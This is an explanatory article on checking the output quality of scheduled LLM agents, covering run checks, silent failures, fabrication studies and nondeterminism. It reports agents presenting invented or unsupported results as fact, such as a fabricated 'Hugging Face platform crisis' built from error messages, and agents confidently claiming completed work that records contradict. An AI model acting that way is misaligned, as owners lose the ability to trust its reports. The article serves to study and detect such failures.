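# Checking the output quality of scheduled LLM agents

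## Scheduled LLM agents and the checks that show they ran

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a mail client, so that the model's output can trigger actions. A scheduled agent runs at set times, such as every night, with nobody watching. People use scheduled agents to write reports, digests and code changes. The owner learns how a run went only from its status, log, output file and sometimes a message. Ordinary software can use these traces to confirm that the agent ran. Confirming that it ran well is harder, because an LLM can write different text on each run and there is usually no reference answer to compare it with.

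Scheduled agents are now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists them for plans from Free to Enterprise, with a limit of three active tasks on the free plan and fifteen on the Enterprise plan. Eligible paying users can have a task run as often as once an hour. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code also offers scheduled tasks, still as a research preview. They run on Anthropic's servers, so they keep working when the owner's laptop is shut. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, the agent takes the top bug from a tracker at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft for review. Google's help page *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* explains that schedules in its agent Gemini Spark can start at a set time or in response to an event, such as an arriving email. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage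 your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns users that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline.

### One night of an example agent

In this hypothetical example, an agent summarises 20 new research papers every night for one reader. It writes 140 summaries a week, of which 5% are bad.

A scheduler, a conventional program that runs continuously, compares the clock with a list of due times. Hermes, an open-source agent, does this every 60 seconds, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* (cron is the traditional Unix program for timed jobs). At 02:00 the summarising job is due, and the scheduler opens a fresh session. The model has no memory of the previous night's run, so its context (the text it receives) must contain everything the job needs: the saved prompt, the reader's interests and the date. Hermes can also add the previous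 run's output, which helps prevent repetition between digests.

The loop then starts with a model call, in which the program sends the context to the LLM. The LLM returns either finished text or a request for a tool, such as a search of a paper archive. The program carries out the request (a tool call), appends the result to the context and calls the model again. One search, twenty downloads and one file write make 22 tool calls if each is done separately. The loop ends when the model returns text without a tool request. By 02:40 the output file contains twenty summaries, and the scheduler emails it to the reader.

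Delivery can fail even when the rest of the run succeeds. Nous Research records delivery status separately, so a run whose text never reached its destination does not show up as a plain "ok".

### What exit codes, heartbeats and log freshness prove

A run check tests whether the agent started, finished or wrote something, regardless of the content. Most run checks used by owners of scheduled jobs are one of three kinds.

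The simplest check is the exit code, a number that every program returns to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means an error. An exit code of 0 proves that the program ended without an error that its code treats as fatal. For an agent, that program is mostly the loop around the model, which can end without an error even if the agent hasn't finished its task. The run statuses in agent products have the same limit. Hermes marks a run as failed only if there is a runtime failure, such as an exception, a timeout or an unreachable model, or if the model puts an agreed failure marker alone on the first line of its answer. Without that marker, a run counts as a success even if the model ends its turn by apologizing for papers it could not open. Anthropic says its "Succeeded" status means that the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked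 network requests and missing tools appear only in the transcript, so the owner has to open the run to find them.

A program that never starts returns no exit code, but a heartbeat can reveal the failure. The job sends this signal to a separate service after each successful run, and the service raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive. WegC Healthchecks, a University of Graz installation of a widely used monitoring tool, describes the technique as a type of dead man's switch. A heartbeat can detect a machine without power, a scheduler that is down, a job that ends with a non-zero exit code and a job that runs for far too long. Setting it up takes one extra command on the job's line, joined by an operator that sends the signal only if the exit code was 0.

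A heartbeat shows that the job reached the command that sends the signal, at about the expected time. The listener should run on another machine so that it can detect when the job's machine is off. Cron's older method of emailing a job's output can't report that failure, because a machine that is switched off sends no email. Heartbeats matter more for agents that write only when there is news. Hermes, for example, lets a monitoring job suppress its message when all is well, so a reader who receives nothing can't tell whether the job found no problems or failed to run.

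Log freshness works from the traces the agent leaves anyway. The check passes if the newest log entry or output file is younger than a set limit:

$$\text{time now} - \text{time of last entry} \le \text{interval} + \text{grace period}$$

For a nightly job with two hours of grace, the file's age limit is 24 + 2 = 26 hours. Suppose the agent writes its file at 02:40 on Tuesday and doesn't start on Wednesday. The check still passes at 04:00 on Wednesday, when the file is 25 hours and 20 minutes old, but fails after 04:40. An owner who looks at 09:00 finds a file that is 30 hours and 20 minutes old instead of the usual 6 hours and 20 minutes.

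The hosted service Healthchecks.io applies the same arithmetic to heartbeats. In *Simple and Effective Cron Job Monitoring*, a job is "Up" until the expected interval since its last signal has passed, "Late" during the grace period, and "Down" after that, when the notification is sent. A variant counts from the scheduled start instead of the last signal. In the Graz example, a job due at 14:00 normally takes 15 to 25 minutes and has 30 minutes of grace, so the alarm comes at 14:30. Under that rule, the paper agent's alarm would come at 04:00 instead of 04:40.

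The grace period should exceed the job's normal duration, or slow runs will trigger false alarms. If it is too long, the check can miss an entire failed run. For a daily job, a 24-hour grace period raises the limit to 48 hours, so if Wednesday's file is missing, Thursday's arrives just in time to prevent an alert.

Even with a sensible limit, a pass proves only that something wrote to the location being checked recently. Hermes saves the error report of a failed run in the same folder as the output of successful ones, so a check on the newest file in that folder would pass on the morning after a crash. Checking the digest itself is safer.

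### What run checks are good for

Run checks are still worth having. They require only a line of configuration and a subtraction, and they catch missed nights, when the reader loses all twenty summaries. On a normal night, an average of one summary is bad. According to the service's own page, a failed cron job can go unnoticed for a long time because it often has no immediate visible consequences.

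If a user's GitHub connection has expired when a run is due, Anthropic's scheduler skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. Skipped runs never start a session, so they leave no transcript. For a nightly task, a 26-hour freshness limit would trigger an alert after the first missed run. Nous Research describes a similar fault on hosted installations, where a job works every time its owner starts it by hand but never starts on its own, and the missed runs again leave no record.

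Some of these failures can be caught before the run. Hermes checks whether the key for the model provider is present, whether the attached instructions have the credentials they require, and whether the delivery target exists. If a check fails, Hermes blocks the job before any model call and sends one alert. A separate command inspects every active job and reports any whose next run time is more than 15 minutes in the past. It exits with code 1 while a problem remains, so another program can pass on the alarm. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published an account by a team that built a similar command for its own agents, covering the connection to the model, the databases and the other services an agent depends on. A lapsed key stops an agent just as it would any other program, so the team overstates its case when it writes that agents do not crash like other software but produce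 plausible output that is subtly wrong. Such output does occur, though, and a dependency check cannot detect it.

### Freshness and content in existing tools

Data pipeline engineers faced this division before agents existed, and their tools reflect it. Dagster is a scheduler for pipelines that produce "assets", such as tables or files. In Dagster's *Asset health monitoring*, each asset can have a freshness policy and a separate asset check on its content. The policy for a table of market risk figures gives a warning after 45 minutes without an update and a failure after an hour. Like the log-freshness rule, the code compares the time since the last update with the limits.

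In Dagster's example code, the content check for the same table is a placeholder that passes at random nine times in ten, which is reasonable in a tutorial. A vendor can ship a complete freshness rule because subtraction works the same way for every table, but only someone who understands market risk can write a content check that specifies what a wrong figure looks like.

NVIDIA's NeMo Gym software runs agents on benchmark tasks and records each attempt, which it calls a rollout. According to NVIDIA's *Rollout Health Checks*, "Health checks do not evaluate whether an answer is correct," so both correct and incorrect rollouts can be marked healthy or unhealthy. One group of checks tests whether every expected rollout exists. A second tests whether each record is complete and consistent: whether it is readable, whether the agent did anything, and whether its last model call failed. Each rollout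 is then marked healthy, unhealthy or, if its record lacks the evidence a check needs, unobserved.

(NVIDIA uses the phrase "rollout quality" for this soundness of the record. It has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.)

In NeMo Gym, a separate component called the verifier checks whether the agent succeeded at the task. Benchmarks can have a verifier because somebody prepared the tasks in advance. The paper agent reads papers that appeared the day before, and nobody has prepared a correct summary of them.

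### What counts as a good summary

Output quality is how true, complete and useful the content is for its purpose. For the paper agent, this means the summary must be true to the paper, include everything important and be relevant to its reader.

A summary is inaccurate if it claims an improvement on all three tests when the paper reports one on a single test. A summary can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by reporting a medical result without mentioning that the study had twelve participants. Or it can be accurate but irrelevant, like a summary of a protein folding paper for someone who asked for papers on LLM evaluation.

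Somebody has to compare the summary with the paper to find the first two faults, and has to know the reader to find the third. All three summaries would be in a file written at 02:40, with an exit code of 0 and a heartbeat that arrived on time. Each would be part of a silent failure, a run that misses its goal without raising an error that reaches a person.

### Measuring how well a check finds bad output

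Any check on output quality will miss some bad summaries and flag some good ones. Five measures describe how often. Imagine a check that gives a verdict on each of the week's 140 summaries, with these results:

| | Bad summaries | Good summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 114 | 116 |
| All | 7 | 133 | 140 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 7 of 140 (5%). Recall is the share of bad outputs that the check flags, 5 of 7 (about 71%). The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the check flags, 19 of 133 (about 14%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, 5 of 24 (about 21%). These counts require a ground truth, meaning a verdict taken as correct, from a person who read the papers or from another trusted record.

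Precision determines how much of the owner's review time goes to summaries that were fine, and it depends heavily on the base rate of bad summaries. If 28 of the 140 summaries were bad instead of 7, the same check, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would flag 20 bad summaries and 16 good ones, and its precision would rise from 21% to 56%. A precision figure from a test set in which half the outputs are failures therefore does not carry over to an agent that fails one time in twenty. Recall can also mislead on its own, because a check that flagged every summary from that agent would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%.

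Some checks, such as an LLM judge (an LLM asked to grade another LLM's work), can give a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for such checks is AUROC, the chance that the check scores a random bad output as worse than a random good one, with a tie counting as half. If one of a night's twenty summaries is bad, and it scores worse than fifteen of the nineteen good ones and ties with none, the AUROC is 15/19, or 0.79. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

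The same measures apply to a heartbeat used as a detector of bad summaries. In a week when the agent ran every night, the heartbeat flags none of the 140 summaries, so its false-alarm rate is 0 of 133 good summaries and its recall is 0 of 7 bad ones. Every pairing of a good summary with a bad one is therefore a tie, and the heartbeat's AUROC is 0.5.

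## How a run can pass every check and still deliver bad output

An owner who says last night's run "worked" may be making any of seven claims, and run checks can confirm only three. The table lists the claims in order for the hypothetical agent that summarises 20 new papers every night.

| Claim | What it means for the paper agent |
|---|---|
| It started | A new session opened at 02:00 |
| It finished | The loop ended without a fatal error |
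| It wrote something | A file with last night's date exists |
| The output is well formed | The file contains twenty summaries, each with a title and a link |
| The claimed effect happened | The agent opened all twenty papers, and the email reached the reader |
| The content is right | Each summary agrees with its paper and includes everything important |
| The reader can use it | The summaries suit the reader's interests, and the reader can find them in the message |

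An exit code or a heartbeat can check the claims only as far as the second, and log freshness only as far as the third. When 5% of its summaries are bad, the paper agent can satisfy the first five claims on an average night and still fail one of the last two.

### Runs that pass one claim and fail the next

Real runs have failed at every point in this sequence. Most of the cases below come from an LLM-based personal assistant that independent researcher Wei Wu designed and operates. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses its failures from April to June, and the follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), adds later ones.

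The assistant includes a watchdog script that monitors the other jobs. One of the script's text-processing commands aborted on invalid characters, and because the script was set to stop at any error, it started but did not finish. Nothing monitored the watchdog itself, so it did not work for seven days.

In another incident, the user got no answer to any message for 13 hours, although runs finished and every component worked as designed. The agent had saved "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which was also the name of a control file. If that file has any content, the surrounding software instructs the model to reply with a short acknowledgement code when nothing needs attention. The program that forwards replies to the chat app removes this code before sending, so the user received nothing.

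Output can also arrive in the wrong form. One of the assistant's programs used line position to identify the fields in the model's answers, with the title on one line and the next field on the line below. The model occasionally left out a line, which shifted every later field by one place. Users then received messages with a separator string as the title. The messages would have passed a freshness check because they were new.

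A well-formed report can describe something that never happened. For about five months, two of the assistant's jobs called a note-saving program with options it did not recognise. The program discarded the text, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned a success code. Wu found 327 of these notes, which had also entered the search index and the nightly synthesis. Similarly, a digest's footer listed nineteen sources as analysed, although four of them had never reached the model. A silent failure is a false success when the agent itself makes such a claim about its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents that confidently report completion when the system's records show otherwise. For the paper agent, the line "20 papers read" at the end of the digest is a claim that can be checked against the download log.

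Even if the agent did everything it says it did, its output can be wrong because a source returned misleading data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Each API received an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. For at least one wrong name, ten APIs returned a success code and the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Three APIs ignored a filter without warning when its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Including cases where pages were cut short without warning, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently in some way. That figure does not measure how often agents make the mistakes tested. If an archive ignored the paper agent's date filter,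 the agent could summarise twenty old papers accurately and present them as new. The agent or a separate check could detect this by comparing the papers' dates with the filter.

Finally, correct content can be hard to use. The chat app in Wu's system collapses messages longer than about 4,000 characters, a limit the app's documentation does not mention. A digest of twenty 200-character summaries reaches that length, so a reader who doesn't expand the message sees only part of it.

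A good run can also fail a check. One of the assistant's quality gates compared the number of rated items with the number of input items. This comparison became meaningless when the output format changed. Four months later, in September 2026, the gate discarded a correctly formatted analysis as unreadable, and the user received only an alert.

### Wu's study of silent failures

Wu calls a failure silent if the error doesn't reach a person in a form they can act on, so a failure that raises an alert can still be silent. In one of Wu's examples, the assistant's evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Daytime jobs had used up the backup LLM provider's free quota, and the provider's response included that explanation. Three programs then passed the error along, and each dropped part of it, leaving only the code and its standard label.

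The assistant has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026. It connects LLMs from eight providers to WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including several that write digests. Its 4,286 unit tests each run a piece of code on a prepared input and compare the result with the expected one. A daily audit runs 827 governance checks, which test whether the code and the installation follow written rules.

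Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, continued for some time while all automatic indicators were green, and ended with a full written analysis of its causes. Twenty-two incidents qualified. Some contained more than one failure, and Wu counted at least 28 silent failures in total.

Each analysis separates three layers of cause. The trigger is the outside event that starts the failure, such as a malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the failure. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it, such as a status file that always reads "ok". Wu argues that fixing only the trigger achieves little because new triggers will keep appearing, while the system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. In one case, the operators added a missing import (a line that makes other code available) in one place,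 and two days later an automated editing tool caused the same error in eight scripts.

### Five mechanisms of silent failure

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice. An earlier version sorted them by the job that failed, but the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | 1 | Correct code meets unexpected behaviour in the operating system or another program | The chat app folds long messages |
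| Wrong design assumption | 4 | Code relies on a layout or format that real data do not follow | A separator appears as a title |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A program drops an error or removes its cause | The alert reads only "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Chained fabrication | 4 | A system turns errors or stray context into confident false output | The "Hugging Face platform crisis", described below |
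| Missed step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Someone omits an operating step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty result looks normal | A finished job never runs because its line is missing from the cron timetable |

Environment quirks contributed to more failures than the table suggests. Wu lists six more events of this kind that did not count as separate incidents.

The silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied disk access to programs started by cron. The operators tested and rejected six explanations, including the drive's format and a loose connection. Their diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The operating system's log showed the cause. Wu also calls this case a 60-day investigation, so the 60 days include time after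 somebody had noticed the fault.

Wu finds that how long a fault goes unnoticed depends much more on how far it is from anything that observes it than on how complicated the code is. A bug in a nightly job's code tends to show up at the next run, but a job missing from the schedule does not run, so it leaves no log to search.

### The "Hugging Face platform crisis"

One of the four fabrications occurred in a nightly job that looks for connections among about 290 saved notes. A single malformed character led to a false industry analysis appearing on the user's phone or computer.

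1. The job makes a series of LLM calls to extract "signals" from the notes and stores the results in a cache. A final call combines the signals into an analysis.
2. Text scraped from a website contained a stray surrogate, one half of a two-part code for a character. Half a code is not valid text.
3. The job writes each request to the LLM in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The writing function raised an error at the stray surrogate and left the request unfinished.
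4. The adapter, a program that passes requests to the LLM provider, rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
5. The extraction step wrote this message to its standard output, the channel through which it also returned its results. The calling script saved everything from that channel as signals, so the cache filled with error messages.
6. The final call asked the LLM to find signals that connected different fields. From the error messages, the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
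7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The first five claims were true of this run. It started, finished and wrote a well-formed analysis that reached the user as intended, but the content of the analysis was wrong.

According to Wu, the model wrote about trouble on a technology platform because that was the most likely narrative to fit a set of error codes. This is a reasonable interpretation of one output, not an experimental result. The explanation for how the error messages reached the model is much firmer, because it traces the data from one program to the next. The most important repair was adding `>&2` to the logging command, which sends its messages to a separate error channel so they can no longer enter the cache as signals. Wu also made the system remove stray surrogates and added warnings about error text to the prompts.

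The other fabrications followed a similar pattern. In one, an automatic alert entered the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked about something else, and the model replied with instructions for changing the Mac's disk permissions. Weeks later, the investigation of the failed backups found that disk permissions were a problem elsewhere in the system. Wu still classes the reply as a fabrication because the model had no grounds for it at the time. In another case, an evening digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's internal list of changes.

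In the remaining case, the bad output came from a simple backup script, which filled a weekly review with leftover headings when the LLM call failed. The script then wrote "llm": true in the status file, as it did after every run. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Gray failure and fail-plausible output

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as a state in which at least one user of a system, either a person or another program, detects a problem while the system's own monitor detects none. In one example from Microsoft's Azure cloud, some virtual machines had severe network problems, possibly because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats still arrived because they took a local route through the host machine instead of the broken network connection. Recovery did not begin until a user reported the problem.

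Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fitting but false. A user whose virtual machine has lost its network knows that something is wrong, but a fail-plausible digest about a crisis at Hugging Face looks ordinary. Huang and colleagues sort failures into four cases by what the monitor and the user observe. The next table adapts their scheme to a digest and adds fail-plausible output.

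| | Reader notices a fault | Reader notices nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Open failure, such as a crash | Early warning or false alarm |
| **Monitor reports no fault** | Gray failure | Healthy run, hidden minor fault or fail-plausible output |

Huang and colleagues treat the bottom right case as no failure, or at most a minor fault with no visible effects yet. That works for a network, where a serious fault eventually slows or stops something, but a false paragraph may never become more noticeable.

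The remedy also differs. For gray failures, Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something closer to what users experience, for example by sending test traffic between servers. The equivalent for a digest would be to confirm that the email arrived and opened correctly, but a digest containing the invented crisis would pass that check. To catch the error, a person or a program has to compare the text with its sources.

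### A controlled test of agents with faulty tools

Wu's four fabrications come from one system, but a laboratory experiment found related behaviour in other agents. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They planned a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs and compared the final answers with known correct ones. Depending on the model, the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26% of these runs. One agent received only half the rows of a truncated file but reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750.

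The fabrication rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. When a tool returned part of the data without an error message, 38% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15% did, while in 78% the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result. Kaynar and colleagues also repeated the tasks with the fault at the same point, changing only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35% of runs with misleading partial data, 20% with a valid but empty result, and 16% with an explicit denial.

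Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on receipt and builds its answer on them. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Adding an instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't reduce fabrication with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, since an agent that hasn't noticed the gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

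These percentages come from runs with a deliberate fault, so they don't measure how often an ordinary nightly run goes wrong. The paper's conclusion that the fault matters more than the model also needs some caution, because the two leave most of the variance in fabrication unexplained. The type of fault explained 6.1% of it and the model 3.8%.

The experiment partly supports Wu's account. It confirms that agents turn faulty input into confident answers, but explicit errors led to fabrication much less often than partial data did, whereas the Hugging Face analysis came from explicit error messages. The results probably differ because of where the errors appeared. Kaynar's agents received an error as the reply to their own tool call, while Wu's final LLM call received the errors where its prompt was supposed to contain signals. For the paper agent, the closest match to partial data is a download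 that stops after a paper's first pages. The agent could then write a fluent summary without having seen the results section, and no tool would have reported an error.

### Why the automatic tests stayed green

Thousands of tests missed Wu's incidents partly because the tests contained the same mistaken assumptions as the code. One function looked for a configuration file in three places, but the file was somewhere else on the live system, so the function ran in a fallback mode without filters for five days. Its unit tests kept passing because they used prepared folders with the same wrong layout.

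Other tests checked the mechanism but not its result. The nightly synthesis once took nearly all its citations from a single month because a fixed window selected notes from one end of the archive. The first repair came with 22 passing tests, but it only moved the bias to the other end. Wu notes that none of the tests checked which months the reader would see.

Some checks were broken. Wu found 67 governance checks that had tested nothing for months. The follow-up reported a weekly health check that had passed for three months while testing the last backup model as if it were the main one. An alert for the loss of all LLMs searched the log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert's unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase.

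Wu also examined how much the governance checks could have helped with the first 15 incidents. For each one, the operators asked whether the checks already in place could have caught it, why they had not, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same class of failure.

| Result | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks could have fully prevented it | 0 |
| Earlier checks gave a partial warning | 2 |
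| No earlier check covered the relevant kind of problem | 12 |
| Later checks block at least half of the same class | 13 |

Wu concludes from this that such checks prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because an incident that the earlier checks had stopped would not have become a silent failure and so could not have entered the sample. The 12 incidents outside the scope of every check are more informative, because running the existing checks more often or more carefully would not have caught them.

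The figure of 13 also depends on the operators' judgment, and "at least half" is a generous threshold for calling a failure blocked. Wu has some evidence for the later checks, since the operators deliberately recreated faults to test them. Those tests confirm that a check detects the fault it was designed to catch. In the follow-up, fixed rules based on past incidents flagged all six known examples of fail-plausible text and none of four new ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that checks designed around known faults can miss new ones.

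*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about 17%. Both of its datasets concern security, and the failures include work that passed its unit tests but didn't meet security requirements. The rate may be quite different for digests, but the study shows that silent failures also occur in agents other than Wu's assistant.

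### Who noticed the failures

Wu estimates that a person looking at the output as an ordinary user discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Typical remarks were that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests and pre-deployment checks found almost none. This comparison is partly circular because Wu excluded any failure that the tests had caught in time, so the 70% does not reflect how many other faults the tests stopped during those eight weeks.

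Wu describes the 70% figure as a qualitative share, and the study gives no count behind it. The follow-up makes the figure harder to interpret. By then the collection had grown to 24 incidents, and Wu labelled each by whether a reader of the delivered text could have detected it. Three were fully detectable, five were partly detectable, and the other 16 left no text for the user that could reveal the problem. If the 70% refers to incidents, a person discovered about 15 of the original 22, and at least seven of those discoveries must have come from something other than reading faulty text. In some cases, a person probably noticed that a report was missing, which a freshness limit on that report could also have detected.

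*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. The 38.3% is lower than the share people discovered in Wu's sample, but unlike that sample, this one includes outages and other failures that automatic monitors detected. In a smaller set of severe incidents, 14.5% involved a service that returned bad output without an error, or a content filter that malfunctioned. Chen and colleagues write that users often reported such cases. They also note that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, so immature monitoring may explain part of the gap between AI and other services.

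Neither percentage can serve as an estimate for another scheduled agent. Wu's is based on eight weeks of data from one computer with one human operator, who Wu acknowledges may be unusually attentive. Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, also helped write the incident reports, classify the failures and draft the paper. No independent person repeated the classification. The sample also omits failures that nobody had noticed by June 2026.

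## Why one good run does not show that the agent is good

Most of Wu's incidents had a fault that somebody could find and repair, but an agent can also write a good digest on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday when nothing has broken. If 5% of the paper agent's summaries are bad, and each one's quality is independent of the others, all twenty summaries in a digest will be good on about 36% of nights ($0.95^{20}$). If 10% are bad, this will happen on about 12% of nights, and if 14% are bad, on about 5%. A reader who checks one whole digest and finds no fault therefore has some evidence about the agent's quality, but not enough to tell which of these three error rates it has.

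Tests with repeated runs have found similar results. In *Unsatz* (2026), two agents each attempted 80 scientific discovery tasks three times. When the first attempt succeeded, 49 of 70 later attempts at the same task also succeeded. When the first attempt failed, 16 of 250 later attempts succeeded. A first success was therefore good evidence that the agent could do the task, but 30% of the attempts that followed one still failed.

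### Sampled tokens

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often a token other than the most likely one is chosen. A decoder, the program that selects tokens, then draws one at random with these probabilities. In a toy four-token example from Hydari and Iqbal's *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the most likely token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the token with the highest score.

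The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so drawing one different token can change everything after it. In a chatbot this may change only the wording, but in the paper agent it can change a search from "LLM evaluation" to "LLM benchmarks", which returns a different list of papers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

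The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. The decoder produces the same text if the seed, model, context and arithmetic are all the same, but on a hosted service the arithmetic usually varies.

### Rounding on a shared server

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why answers to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.

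A model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. This shifts the token scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used replacement code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this code took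 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

SGLang, an open-source model server, now offers this kind of repeatable processing, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). An owner who runs the model on such a server can remove this source of variation, but a customer of a hosted service cannot control the other requests in the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the answers, especially those of models that write out long reasoning first.

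### Changing inputs, tools and providers

Most of what changes from night to night is outside the model. The papers are new, the archive may rank its search results differently, and a download may time out. The table applies Hydari and Iqbal's classification of these sources of change to the paper agent.

| Source of variation | What can change | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Search terms, choice of which findings to mention | Set the temperature to 0 or fix the seed, if the provider allows it |
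| Rounding | The winner of a near tie between tokens | Run the model on a server with batch-independent arithmetic |
| Context | The date, the previous digest, the list of tools | Save the full context and reuse it in a test |
| Tools and sources | Search results, incomplete downloads | Record the tool results and replay them in a test |
| The program around the model | Retries, timeouts, reading of the model's output | Keep one version and fixed timing rules |
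| Provider | Model version, routing between servers | Request a specific model by name; the rest is up to the provider |

Saved contexts and recorded tool results remove variation only from tests. A live agent needs current search results, because a digest based on last month's would be useless. Ambiguous instructions can also leave room for variation, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines them as a separate possible cause of inconsistent results. For example, a prompt that asks for "important" papers allows a different selection each night. The owner can reduce this variation by stating what counts as important.

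### Repeatable output can still be bad

If the owner removed every source of variation listed in the table, an agent that misread a results table in a paper would misread it the same way on every attempt. The Feynman answers show the opposite case. They differ, but both are true because Queens is part of New York City.

Less randomness can even make an agent worse. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Another solved about 64% at either setting. For all six combinations of model and agent program, the scores varied at least as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting.

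Even a perfectly repeatable agent would get new papers tomorrow. It would always summarize a given paper the same way, but it would summarize some papers well and others badly, and the owner wouldn't know in advance which. Quality is therefore a property of the distribution of outputs that the agent produces from the inputs it is likely to get. The paper agent's 5% is one measure of this distribution, and a single night's digest is a sample of twenty summaries from it.

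### The chance of an unbroken run of successes

An agent's average success rate does not show how likely it is to succeed every time it repeats a task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that $k$ independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service, and an attempt succeeds if the agent leaves the shop's database in the one correct state and gives the customer the required information.

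If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The measure pass^k is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten attempts, pass^5 is 50%, because 126 of the 252 possible sets of five exclude the failed attempt. The older measure pass@k gives the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run the tests on five attempts and keep one that works. A scheduled agent usually delivers its only attempt, so its owner needs pass^k.

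If each night succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $k$ good nights in a row is $p^k$. An agent that succeeds on 95% of nights has about a 21% chance of 30 good nights in a row. A perfect month doesn't prove much either, since an agent that fails one night in ten still has a 4% chance of one. If a good night required twenty good summaries, the paper agent would do far worse, because it produces that many on only 36% of nights.

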